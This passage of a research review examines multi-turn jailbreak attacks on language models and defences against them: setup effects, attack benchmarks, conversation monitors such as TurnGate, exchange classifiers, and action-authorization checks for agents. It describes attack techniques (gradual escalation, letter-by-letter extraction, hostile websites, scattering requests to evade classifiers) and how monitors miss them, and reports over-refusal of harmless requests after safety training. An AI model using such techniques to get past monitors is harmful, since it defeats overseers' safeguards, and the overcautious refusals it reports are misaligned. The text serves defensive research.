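The result is rounded up, and T is a constant that depends on the model's design. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the conversation favours desirable content. If it is negative, the model switches at once. The bottom measures how much each desirable output pulls the model towards undesirable content, which can happen because a desirable answer can lie close on the map to an undesirable one on the same subject. If the bottom is negative, desirable outputs reinforce one another, and a model that starts with desirable output need never switch.

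Johnson and Huo illustrate this with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral item A = (0.4, −0.3). With T set to 1, a conversation containing two neutral items gives n* = 2. Adding two items that lean towards the undesirable content, each (0.2, 0.2), makes the switch happen earlier, at n* = 1, while adding two that lean away from it, each (−0.2, −0.2), delays it to n* = 4. In this model, the content of the early turns can matter more than their number.

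Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes a demonstration in which researchers asked GPT-2 (2019) about vaccines, hurting others and self-harm. The answers were acceptable when the vaccine question came first and worrying when it came last.

Johnson and Huo first tested the formula on 18 combinations of prompts and small models. It correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 16 of them, only three more than always guessing "immediate" would have got right. A follow-up, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), reports 19 correct out of 21 and extends the test to Pythia-12B, a much larger model. It compares the 19 out of 21 with a coin toss, which is easier to beat than always guessing the more common outcome. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* also gives 19 out of 21, while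 Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 out of 19. The difference may come from borderline cases, two of which the researchers left out of one count in their earlier paper.

The formula also handles negation poorly. "The Earth is not flat" uses much the same words as the false claim it denies, so the vectors can make a correct answer look undesirable.

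Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the approach is like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug. According to UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses*, he also objected that it doesn't account for safety training and that the tests used older open models. The point about safety training is a serious objection here, because a model without it has no trained refusals to lose. Johnson replied that the tested models work on the same mechanical principles as advanced ones. In their paper, he and Huo accept that safety training could move desirable and undesirable content far enough apart to prevent a switch, but argue that new subjects or hostile prompts could bring the problem back.

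Johnson and Huo also cite a study in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT 20 times each and judged 53% of the replies harmful. They consider the pattern of results compatible with their formula. But they couldn't calculate any predictions, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's internal vectors, and other explanations would fit a 53% failure rate just as well.

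A better test is already possible with GPT-OSS-20B, which has public weights and safety training and failed in many of Salmani and Lewis's conversations. Johnson and Huo could calculate n* for those conversations and check whether it predicts which reply failed first in each.

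## Whether the early turns cause the later failure

Many claims about multi-turn attacks rest on a short argument:

1. Attacks spread over several turns succeed more often than attacks made in one message.
2. Attacks spread over several turns differ from one-message attacks in having earlier turns.
3. Therefore, the earlier turns cause the extra successes.

*AutoAdv* (2025) found that five-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often as single-turn ones, and attributed the difference to both the attacker's use of feedback and a gradual weakening of the model's defences.

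The first premise is often true, although Amazon's three models were exceptions in Cisco's tests. The second premise is true but incomplete, because the two kinds of attack usually differ in several other ways. The conclusion would follow only if the earlier turns were the sole difference.

An early turn can cause a later failure by changing how the model responds to the last message or by changing which last message the attacker sends. Only the first is a setup effect. If the last message gets the same answer in a new chat, the earlier turns didn't change the model's response, even if the attacker would never have thought of that message without them.

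### Other explanations for the extra successes

A long attack usually gets more attempts, which can raise its success rate. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations, and ran the scripts on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (2025), with GPT-4o mini as the judge. A single attempt succeeded for 26.6% of the scripts, at least one of five for 66.5%, and at least one of ten for 77.9%. The scripts were the same each time, so the extra attempts alone nearly tripled the success rate.

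The attacker may also learn from the model's replies. If the model objects to a phrase, the attacker can drop it, and the improved wording might work even on a model that hasn't seen the earlier messages. The STAR experiment described earlier partly tested this. When the researchers hid the history from the model but let the attack continue, most of the attack's success remained. Feedback also makes *AgentLAB*'s comparison of long and one-shot injections harder to interpret.

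Scoring a multi-turn attack with a lenient judge can make it look more effective if researchers compare the result with a figure from a stricter judge. On the same DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of first attempts as successes, while GPT-4o mini counted 26.6%. But a stricter judge can be less accurate. When people checked a sample of this model's replies, they agreed with Llama Guard on 77.2% and with GPT-4o mini on only 13.4%. All of GPT-4o mini's errors were harmful replies it had missed.

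Finally, the last message might have worked alone. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a persuasion attack mostly succeeded on its first turn, although they had trained it to succeed early. *M2S* (2025) found that multi-turn attacks can work as well or better when merged into one message, which suggests that the preparation doesn't have to be spread over several turns.

### Five attacks under the same rules

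In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the number of attempts and the choice of judge affect comparisons between attacks. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first under each attack's original rules and with its own judge. They then ran a controlled version with the two restrictions described earlier, the ten-exchange budget and the requirement that three judges agree.

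| Attack | GPT-4o (2024), own rules | GPT-4o, same rules | GPT-5 (2025), own rules | GPT-5, same rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

The ranking changed on both models. On GPT-5, Foot-In-The-Door fell from second place to last, and Crescendo rose from last to second. Crescendo ranked first on GPT-4o and on two Llama 3 models (2024) once the rules were the same. Its lead over X-Teaming on GPT-4o was only about 12 requests out of 159 and could be chance, but Foot-In-The-Door's fall is far too large to be chance.

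The attacks' success rates fell for different reasons. On GPT-4o, the smaller budget alone cut ActorBreaker's rate from 64.8% to 30.8%. It cut Foot-In-The-Door's rate only from 86.8% to 79.3%, and the stricter judging accounted for the rest of that attack's drop.

The controlled rates are also biased. Requiring three judges to agree will reject some real successes, because one judge's mistake is enough to rule a success out. An attack may also stop as soon as its own judge declares success. If the other judges later disagree, the attack has lost turns it could have used to get a more harmful answer. The controlled rates may therefore understate how often attacks with lenient judges succeed.

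Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two most successful attacks under the controlled rules, generate each message in response to the model's last reply, while the other three use messages planned in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain their higher success rates. Feedback could help the attacker find better wording, or it could help each message make better use of what the model has already conceded, which would be a setup effect.

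MT-JailBench compares multi-turn attacks with one another, not with the same requests sent alone, so it doesn't measure the setup effect. It does show that budgets and judges can change a success rate by 50 points or more, which is larger than most of the gaps researchers have attributed to early turns.

### Comparing conversations of different lengths

Song and colleagues compared single-message attacks with scripted conversations of two to six turns. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. Six-turn conversations raised success by up to 44.8% on the five kinds of harm where single messages did worst.

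This comparison strongly favours the conversations. A different program wrote the single messages, so the two sets differ in more than length. When building the benchmark, the researchers generally kept a new conversation only if it succeeded in at least 75% of its tests, across four models and more than one judge. The single messages weren't selected this way. Choosing the five categories with the lowest single-message rates also favours the conversations, because some of those rates were probably low by chance.

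A smaller test in the same study avoids much of this selection. The researchers used their program to turn each of 50 new harmful requests into conversations, without first discarding the ones that failed.

| Model | Single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (2025) | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

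The shorter conversations now have an advantage of between 3 and 13 points. Adding more turns made little difference on two of the models and lowered the rate on Llama. Even the remaining differences are uncertain, because a single-message rate of 8% means 4 successes out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%.

They also aren't effects of setup alone, because the program reworded each request as well as adding turns. Some of the conversations may have ended up asking for something milder than the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in meaning, the researchers found an average similarity to the original request of 0.83 for the shorter conversations and 0.78 for the longer ones.

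### The same request with and without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, measured the setup effect much more directly. They had GPT-5 write 1,500 scripts of five user messages each, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each script moved from general questions to a harmful request. They sent each full script to seven models, then sent only its last message in a new conversation.

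This design rules out most of the other explanations. The scripts were fixed, so the attacker learned nothing from the replies. Each condition used one attempt and the same judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The last message was identical in both conditions and restated the attacker's supposed reason for asking, so it made sense without the earlier turns. The table gives success rates in percent, with the setup effect in percentage points.

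| Model | Illegal, alone | Illegal, with history | Setup effect | Offensive, alone | Offensive, with history | Setup effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.7 | 33.5 | +32.8 | 88.0 | 97.4 | +9.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 27.4 | 59.4 | +32.0 | 73.8 | 66.0 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 28.9 | 43.9 | +15.0 | 78.8 | 84.6 | +5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 11.6 | 24.1 | +12.5 | 78.8 | 68.2 | −10.6 |
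| GPT-5 nano (2025) | 11.8 | 14.4 | +2.6 | 71.2 | 80.8 | +9.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 0.1 | 1.7 | +1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 1.3 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The result for GPT-4o mini on illegal activities is strong evidence that earlier turns can cause a failure. The last message almost never worked alone, but it worked a third of the time after the earlier turns. The number of attempts, the wording of the message and the judge were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

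The early turns made less difference for GPT-5. Attacks involving illegal activities succeeded 43.9% of the time with the full history and 28.9% with the last message alone, so about two-thirds of the successes would be expected even without the history. Reporting only the 43.9% would greatly overstate the effect of the early turns.

For offensive content, the history made almost no difference on average across the seven models, and it lowered the success rate on two of them. The fall on GPT-5 mini is too large to be chance. Perhaps the earlier messages made the subject of the request more obvious. The Kumarappan and Mujoo average for GPT-5 mini increases by just 0.95 points because it combines this clear fall with a clear rise for the other kind of content.

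#### Doubts about the scoring and the controls

The rates for offensive content are hard to trust because the judge was instructed to count any reply containing quotation marks or double asterisks as an article, and therefore as a success, unless the reply was purely a refusal. One published success, from GPT-5, begins with a disclaimer that the account is fictional and not an endorsement. The same rule applied with and without the history, so it doesn't automatically create a setup effect. But if earlier turns made a model more likely to use bold text, the judge could record that as a loss of safety.

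Kumarappan and Mujoo report that the judge agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time. Their error counts imply a sample of about 300 replies, of which only 34 were real jailbreaks. The judge counted nearly a third of all replies in the study as successes, so the sample seems to have contained too few replies that are difficult to judge.

The researchers chose the scripts after extensive trials to find ones that worked, so the setup effect might be smaller in other conversations. They also had no neutral history for comparison, so some of GPT-4o mini's 32.8-point rise could come from the mere presence of earlier turns. That seems unlikely to explain most of such a large rise after only four short exchanges, but nobody has ruled it out.

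Gemini's low rates also include cases in which Google's filters blocked the request before the model wrote anything, so the rates measure how well the whole service resisted these scripts, not how the model alone responded to a conversation history.

### How much of the history an attack needs

Wei and colleagues took attacks that had already worked and removed the attacker's earliest messages. They sent the remaining messages unchanged in a new conversation, and the model wrote new replies. If a shortened attack scored about the same as the original, the removed messages hadn't been necessary.

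They call the length of the shortest version that works the effective horizon. Let vⱼ be the score that the original attack reached at turn j, and let ṽⱼ,ₖ be the score from sending only the last k messages up to that turn. Then:

H_eff = the smallest k for which ṽⱼ,ₖ ≥ vⱼ − ε

ε is the largest drop in score the researchers allow. Dividing H_eff by j gives the share of the attacker's messages the attack still needs. If no version reaches the required score, the effective horizon is undefined.

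In one five-turn attack, the scores after each turn were 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, where 5 counts as success. The fifth message alone scored 4, but the fourth and fifth together scored 5. The effective horizon was therefore 2 of the 5 turns, a ratio of 0.4. The attack would have succeeded without the first three messages, even though the score rose from 1 to 4 while the attacker was sending them.

The main results come from X-Teaming attacks on Llama 3.3 70B (2024), scored by GPT-4o. Across 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.512, or about 2.6 of the five messages. Successful two-turn attacks averaged 0.73. Since a two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, the last message alone was enough in about 54% of them. For another attack, TROJail, on Llama 3.1 8B (2024), the two-turn average was 0.68, so the last message alone was enough in about 64% of cases.

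#### Evidence for both sides

These results count against the idea that a long conversation gradually makes a model more likely to comply. If every step were necessary, the ratios would be close to 1. The results also support the view that early turns often help the attacker without making the attack more effective. As Wei and colleagues point out, the removed messages may have helped the attacker find the later ones.

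The same results support a setup effect. If the last message were always enough on its own, the average ratio for five-turn attacks would be 0.2. The actual average is higher, which means that the typical attack needed one or two messages before the last one. In nearly half of the two-turn X-Teaming attacks, the first message was necessary by this measure. Preparation may therefore matter, but it may only need to be short.

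Some last messages may need an earlier turn only because they refer back to it and make little sense without it. The method would still count that turn as necessary.

#### What chance could produce

Chance is a more serious problem, because a model may answer the same messages differently each time. Suppose any version of an attack has a 20% chance of reaching the required score, whether it contains one message or five, so the history makes no difference. If researchers try each length once and record the shortest version that works, the average ratio will be about 0.51 for five-turn attacks and about 0.72 for two-turn attacks. These are almost exactly the published averages for X-Teaming.

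The history may still have made a difference, since a success rate of 20% would be low for messages that had already worked once, and at that rate no version would work for about a third of the five-turn attacks. But the average ratios alone can't rule out that the history had no effect. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would make the estimates more robust. With enough replays, the researchers could directly compare the success rates for one to five messages. Equal rates would mean that the earlier messages had no effect on the model. If the rate instead rose sharply from one message to two and then levelled off, the case for a short setup phase would be much stronger.

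### An experiment that would decide the matter

A better experiment would begin with a fixed set of harmful requests, each worded to make sense without any history. The researchers would send every request under three conditions: alone, after an attacker's preparation, and after a neutral conversation with the same number of turns and about as many words. They would choose the requests and histories before learning which combinations worked.

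Each condition would get the same number of attempts, with no rewording. The judge would see the request and the final reply, but not the earlier turns or the condition. The researchers would need about 385 requests per condition to reliably detect a rise from 40% after the neutral history to 50% after the attacker's, if the groups were independent. They would probably need fewer if all three conditions used the same requests.

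One objection is that this experiment would leave out real attackers' ability to adapt, which makes them dangerous. A fixed request can't show how often an adaptive attacker would succeed, but researchers could measure that separately by showing the attacker the model's replies while hiding the history from the model, as the STAR experiment did. Blind judging also misses attacks that spread the harmful information over several replies and end with one that looks harmless. For those, the judge would have to assess everything the attacker obtained.

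Kumarappan and Mujoo's design is close to this one but lacks the neutral history. Xu and colleagues varied the number of helpful steps before an attack (zero, one, three or five), also without neutral pages of equal length. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) offers a useful method for finding which earlier reply mattered. It changes one of the model's replies in a finished conversation and sends the same later user messages again. So far the paper has tested this on ordinary conversations, not attacks.

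*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to using a matched history. The study tests whether a model is more likely to grant a small request after refusing a large one. Nine models each received 60 fixed requests under three main conditions: alone, after the model had refused a larger request on the same subject, and after it had refused a large one on a different subject. Ten repeats of each request in each condition gave 16,200 conversations. In another condition, the model first answered a harmless message on a related subject.

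That harmless exchange lowered compliance on all nine models, which shows that an earlier turn can make a model more cautious. If small acts of cooperation generally made models more willing to grant the next request, the exchange should have raised compliance. The result doesn't contradict the increases that Kumarappan and Mujoo found, because a single friendly turn is much weaker preparation than a full escalation.

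Refusing an unrelated request lowered compliance on seven models but raised it on the two largest Claude Opus models. On every model, compliance was higher after a refusal on the same subject than after either an unrelated refusal or the harmless exchange. The models seem to respond to how the two requests are related, not just to having refused something.

The researchers note that they did not test a harmless earlier turn on an unrelated subject. They therefore can't tell whether refusing an earlier request on an unrelated subject lowers compliance because the model has refused something or because the subject has changed.

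## Defences that judge the whole conversation

A filter that checks each message separately can't see what the earlier ones contributed to the last.

### Messages that pass one at a time

Suppose a newspaper has a chatbot for its daily word puzzle. The bot may give hints but must not reveal the five-letter answer, and a filter blocks any message that asks for the answer or contains it.

1. The user asks how the puzzle works, and the bot explains.
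2. The user asks for the first letter as a hint, and the bot gives it.
3. The user writes, "And the next one?" The bot gives the second letter.
4. The user asks the same question three more times and gets the other three letters.

The filter passes every message because none asks for the answer or contains it. A monitor that read the whole conversation could stop the bot at the fourth letter, when most players could guess the word. It would need to read the bot's replies as well as the user's questions, because the same questions could have left the answer secret if the bot had replied to "And the next one?" with a vague clue.

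Verifying the stored history or checking new memory entries wouldn't help here, because every message is genuine and the bot saves nothing. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* notes that a detector scoring only the user's prompt also misses instructions planted in retrieved documents.

### Monitors that read the conversation

#### TurnGate

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that reads each reply before the user sees it. TurnGate uses the conversation so far, the user's new message and the proposed reply to decide whether to pass or block that reply. In the paper's tests, a block ended the conversation.

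They define the right moment to block as the first turn at which the user would have enough information to achieve the harmful goal:

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

Here xₜ is everything the monitor reads at turn t, and g is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve g with that information. If no turn qualifies, t* is infinite and the monitor should never block. In the puzzle, t* is the turn whose letter reveals the word.

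Shen and colleagues used an automated attacker to search for conversations that extracted harmful information about chemistry or cybersecurity from GPT-5.2 (2025). They collected 8,000 of these and 8,000 harmless conversations with similar technical vocabulary. They used this data to train Qwen3-4B (2025), a small model, first on labelled turns and then by reinforcement learning. The reward favoured blocking at t* and penalised blocking too early, missing the attack or interrupting a harmless conversation.

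The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on new conversations from the same collection. The last three columns divide up the harmful ones.

| Monitor | Harmless, passed | Harmful, blocked at t* | Blocked too early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
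| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024), reading messages and replies | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Llama Guard had access to the whole conversation and still missed almost every attack, so access alone is not enough. The training labels also matter. When the researchers trained the same small model on whether a conversation was harmful, but not on when it became harmful, it missed fewer attacks than TurnGate but wrongly blocked 39% of the harmless conversations.

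The evidence that a monitor needs to read the proposed reply is weaker. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it could read the replies, although it also blocked fewer harmless conversations. Its instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replies. Training TurnGate once with replies and once without would isolate that effect.

TurnGate did much worse on subjects outside its training. A version trained only on chemistry missed 11.8% of the chemistry attacks and 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, although the researchers call the overall loss of performance moderate.

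TurnGate was also tested against a live attacker that returned to an earlier point in the conversation whenever it was stuck. The attacker succeeded on 26% of goals with five probing attempts per goal, and on just under 68% with 25. Five independent rounds of five attempts, each with a 26% success rate, would give about 78%, so extra tries alone could explain the rise. The same attack system had generated TurnGate's training data, and TurnGate helped less against a different one.

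Shen and colleagues say the added delay is negligible because the monitor is small and outputs a single token. But many chatbots display a reply as the model writes it, and TurnGate has to read the whole reply before the user sees any of it.

*THRD* (2026) describes a defence that avoids this wait by evaluating a reply after the user has received it and using the verdict at the next turn. This defence could work against a slow escalation, but in the puzzle would catch the decisive letter one turn too late.

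Other systems combine the risk of each turn into one score. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises this approach. If nine turns have a risk of 0.1 and the tenth has a risk of 0.9, the average is 0.18, the same as for ten mildly concerning turns. A monitor can also warn the model and let it decide how to respond. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trained a separate model on human-labelled conversations to give such warnings, and reports that it reduced attack success by 51.2%.

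#### Anthropic's exchange classifiers

Anthropic's first system of this kind used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the reply without the prompt. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past this design by scattering a request through a long harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so it made sense only alongside the prompt. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing it.

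Paid testers then tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The cost column is scaled so that the older design equals 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
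|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper reports that testers found less than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt in the first exchange classifier as in the older design. But they found only two in 226,000 attempts, and at the older rate they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 in about 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement.

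Most of the savings in compute come from checking in stages. In the final system, a probe (a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity) checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more compute. The system then combines the two scores.

Training the probe raised a problem that affects any monitor that has to judge a conversation before it ends. Two conversations can share a harmless opening and then diverge, with only one becoming harmful. If the labels apply to whole exchanges, the same opening counts as harmful in one and harmless in the other, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% risk for it. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position t by its current harm score z:

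Weight of position t = e^(zₜ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless in both conversations and learn mainly from the part where the harm appears.

In a December 2025 trial, the final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper compares this with the older design's 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of that design refused only 0.073%, so reading the whole exchange can't explain most of the drop.

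In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Experts outside the paid programme did find such attacks on the two-classifier version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The results don't separate multi-turn attacks from other kinds, so they show that the system is hard to beat but not how well it handles a setup phase. The system covers only a narrow range of subjects, which makes it easier to keep false alarms low.

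### Training on multi-turn attacks

Developers can also train the model itself to recognise where a conversation is heading. Ma, Liu and colleagues (*ShallowDefend*, 2026) build on the finding that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. They train a model to begin each reply by briefly assessing the user's intent, then decide whether to comply or refuse, and only then answer. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, the answer was safe every time, even before training.

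Half of the training conversations were attacks of five kinds, including Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door, and half were harmless. In one version of the training, a program rewarded the model if its decision on the last turn matched the known type of conversation. In the other, a classifier judged the answer, and the model could also redirect the user to something safe. GPT-5 mini scored the main tests with access to the full conversation.

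| Model | Safe, average of five tests | Safe, human-written attacks | Wrong refusals, XSTest | Wrong refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024), untrained | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, rewarded by rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama, rewarded by classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025), untrained | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, rewarded by rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
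| Qwen, rewarded by classifier | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The gains in safety are large, but so is the loss of helpfulness. XSTest and XSB measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, and on XSB three of the four trained models refused at least half. It is hard to call this loss modest, as Ma and colleagues do, for a nurse or a security engineer whose ordinary questions look like these. Some of the safety improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind, as with the safety-trained reasoning models discussed earlier.

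The human-written attacks were the hardest of the five tests, even though two of the five kinds of attack used in training also appear in that collection. The rule-trained Llama gave safe replies to 99.5% of attacks built from HarmBench requests but only 58.5% of the human-written ones.

*TRACE* argues that training on multi-turn conversations covers only the attack strategies those conversations contain. It instead trains models on single harmful requests, each paired with a safe and an unsafe answer, and adjusts the probability of individual words in those answers. Across five models and seven multi-turn attacks, this lowered the average attack success rate from 52.81% to 28.98%. Scores on two general ability tests fell by at most 1.23 points.

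The paper also gives conditions under which training on single requests should carry over to conversations:

R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε−Δ))] · B + L

R is the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation, and B is a measure of the untrained model's risk. ρ is the share of B that involves the same harmful aims as the training requests. Training divides the risk on those requests by at least e^Δ, and moving from a single request to a conversation can change the risk by a factor of up to e^ε. L is any risk that training adds elsewhere.

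Suppose ρ is 0.8 and Δ is 3, so that training cuts the risk on the covered requests to a twentieth. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 31% of B, plus L. If ε is 1.5, meaning that a conversation can make the risk about 4.5 times higher or lower, the limit is the whole of B, so a setup effect that large removes the guarantee of improvement. Even with a small setup effect, a low limit doesn't prove that the model is safer than it was before training, because B comes from the trained model's conversations.

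### Restarting or shortening the context

A developer can remove a setup phase by opening a new conversation, or by deleting older messages before the model replies. Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparison of scripts with and without their earlier turns suggests roughly how much this would help. For illegal activities, a reset before the last message would have prevented nearly all of GPT-4o mini's failures but only about a third of GPT-5's. These figures come from measuring an attack rather than testing a defence, and they assume a reset at exactly the right moment.

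An attacker who expects resets can put the useful parts of the conversation into one message, as in the merged attacks from the *M2S* study.

Resets also remove useful context for every user. Someone halfway through a tax return would have to supply the figures again and repeat the decisions already made. Carrying over a summary preserves some of this context, but the summary may omit a constraint or keep a false claim. Losing context can also put the user at risk. If a man mentioned his kidney disease an hour ago, a model that no longer has that message could recommend a painkiller that is dangerous for him.

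A reset can even help an attacker if the monitor loses the history too. In the puzzle, the user could start a new chat before each question and ask for a different letter each time. Shortening only the model's copy and keeping the full record for the monitor would be safer, but this means storing more of the conversation, which reduces the user's privacy.

### Limits on what an agent can do

All these defences depend on recognising an attack or avoiding its influence. A developer can instead restrict the actions an agent can take, so that a successful attack can do less damage. If a company's payment system requires a manager's approval above a certain amount, the agent can't bypass that rule, even if a website has misled it.

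Xu and colleagues proposed action-authorization separation (AAS) as a remedy for Earn-then-Exploit, their attack by a website that gives real help first. Before any action on the company's list of sensitive operations, the agent makes three checks:

- **Source:** The action must come from the user or a system rule, or the user must have explicitly endorsed it in the current conversation.
- **Necessity:** There must be no safe way to achieve the goal without the action.
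- **Authorization:** The company's permission table must allow whoever originated the action to perform that kind of operation. Anything not in the table is forbidden.

The agent may take action a only if it passes all three checks: Allow(a) = SrcOK(a) ∧ Nec(a) ∧ Auth(a). If any check fails, the agent must reject the action. It then takes a safe route if there is one, and otherwise reports that it can't proceed.

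In one of the paper's examples, a website helps an agent connect two systems, then tells the agent to load an extra package of rules. The request comes from the website, so it fails the source check. The connection already works, so the package isn't necessary. The permission table also doesn't allow the website to load software.

Xu and colleagues tested AAS and four other defences in their 56 simulated workplaces, again allowing the attack two tries in each.

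| Defence | Attack success, Codex | Attack success, ZCode | Tasks completed, Codex | Tasks completed, ZCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 67.9% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Instruction hierarchy | 12.5% | 17.9% | 83.9% | 69.6% |
| Verifiable credentials | 17.9% | 12.5% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 14.3% | 83.9% | 94.6% |
| StruQ | 8.9% | 21.4% | 80.4% | 94.6% |
| AAS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

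The first alternative gives web content less authority than the user's instructions. The second accepts only identifiers that appear in a trusted registry. CaMeL tracks which information came from untrusted sources, and StruQ separates instructions from retrieved facts. AAS was the only defence that stopped every attack on both agents, and the agents completed every task with it in place.

#### How much the zero means

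The researchers tested AAS only against Earn-then-Exploit, the attack they had designed, and not against the four older attacks from their main experiment or a website revised to defeat AAS. Earn-then-Exploit succeeded against AAS in none of 56 workplaces, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The test also made the necessity check easy. Every workplace had a route that avoided the harmful action, so an agent that refused every sensitive operation could still have completed every task. The 100% completion rate therefore doesn't show whether AAS would let an agent delete an archive when its user wanted it deleted.

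The formula could also block actions the user has approved. If a website suggests an action and the user endorses it, the action passes the source check. But the authorization check still looks for the action's originator in the permission table, and the website won't be there. The agent would have to refuse unless the endorsement makes the user the originator, which the paper doesn't specify.

A more basic weakness is that AAS was only text in the system prompt. The prompt listed the sensitive operations and included the permission table, but the agent had to apply the checks itself. An agent that misjudged where a request came from could approve a forbidden action, and agents don't always follow their prompts, as the repeated reminders in *AgentLAB* showed. Xu and colleagues also rewrote CaMeL and StruQ as instructions for the comparison. CaMeL was designed to enforce its rules in software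 and StruQ to work through training, so the table doesn't show how the originals would perform.

The idea is still sound, and moving the authorization check out of the prompt would make it much stronger. The company's software could look up the permission table itself and refuse an unauthorized action even if the agent had approved it. Necessity would be harder to check this way, because a program can't easily tell whether a different action would achieve what the user wants.

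### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 105 false alarms for each attack caught.

The error rate for harmless conversations matters far more here than the detection rate. Catching all 100 attacks would still leave about 100 false alarms for each attack. If the monitor flagged only 0.05% of all conversations, the rate in Anthropic's trial, it would raise 500 flags per million. If 95 of those flags were real attacks, there would be about four false alarms for each attack caught.

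TurnGate wrongly blocked 16.6% of harmless conversations, but that rate doesn't apply to ordinary chats, because the researchers chose harmless conversations that resembled attacks. Someone planning a birthday party would presumably be blocked much less often. The rate is more relevant to chemists and security staff, who would face most of the wrongful blocks.

A monitor that decides at every turn is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation. If each turn has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would trigger at least one. A developer therefore needs to know whether a published error rate is per turn or per conversation.

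A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 100 false alarms and 90 real attacks from the million conversations. But real checks tend to make some of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This may be why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well.

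### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

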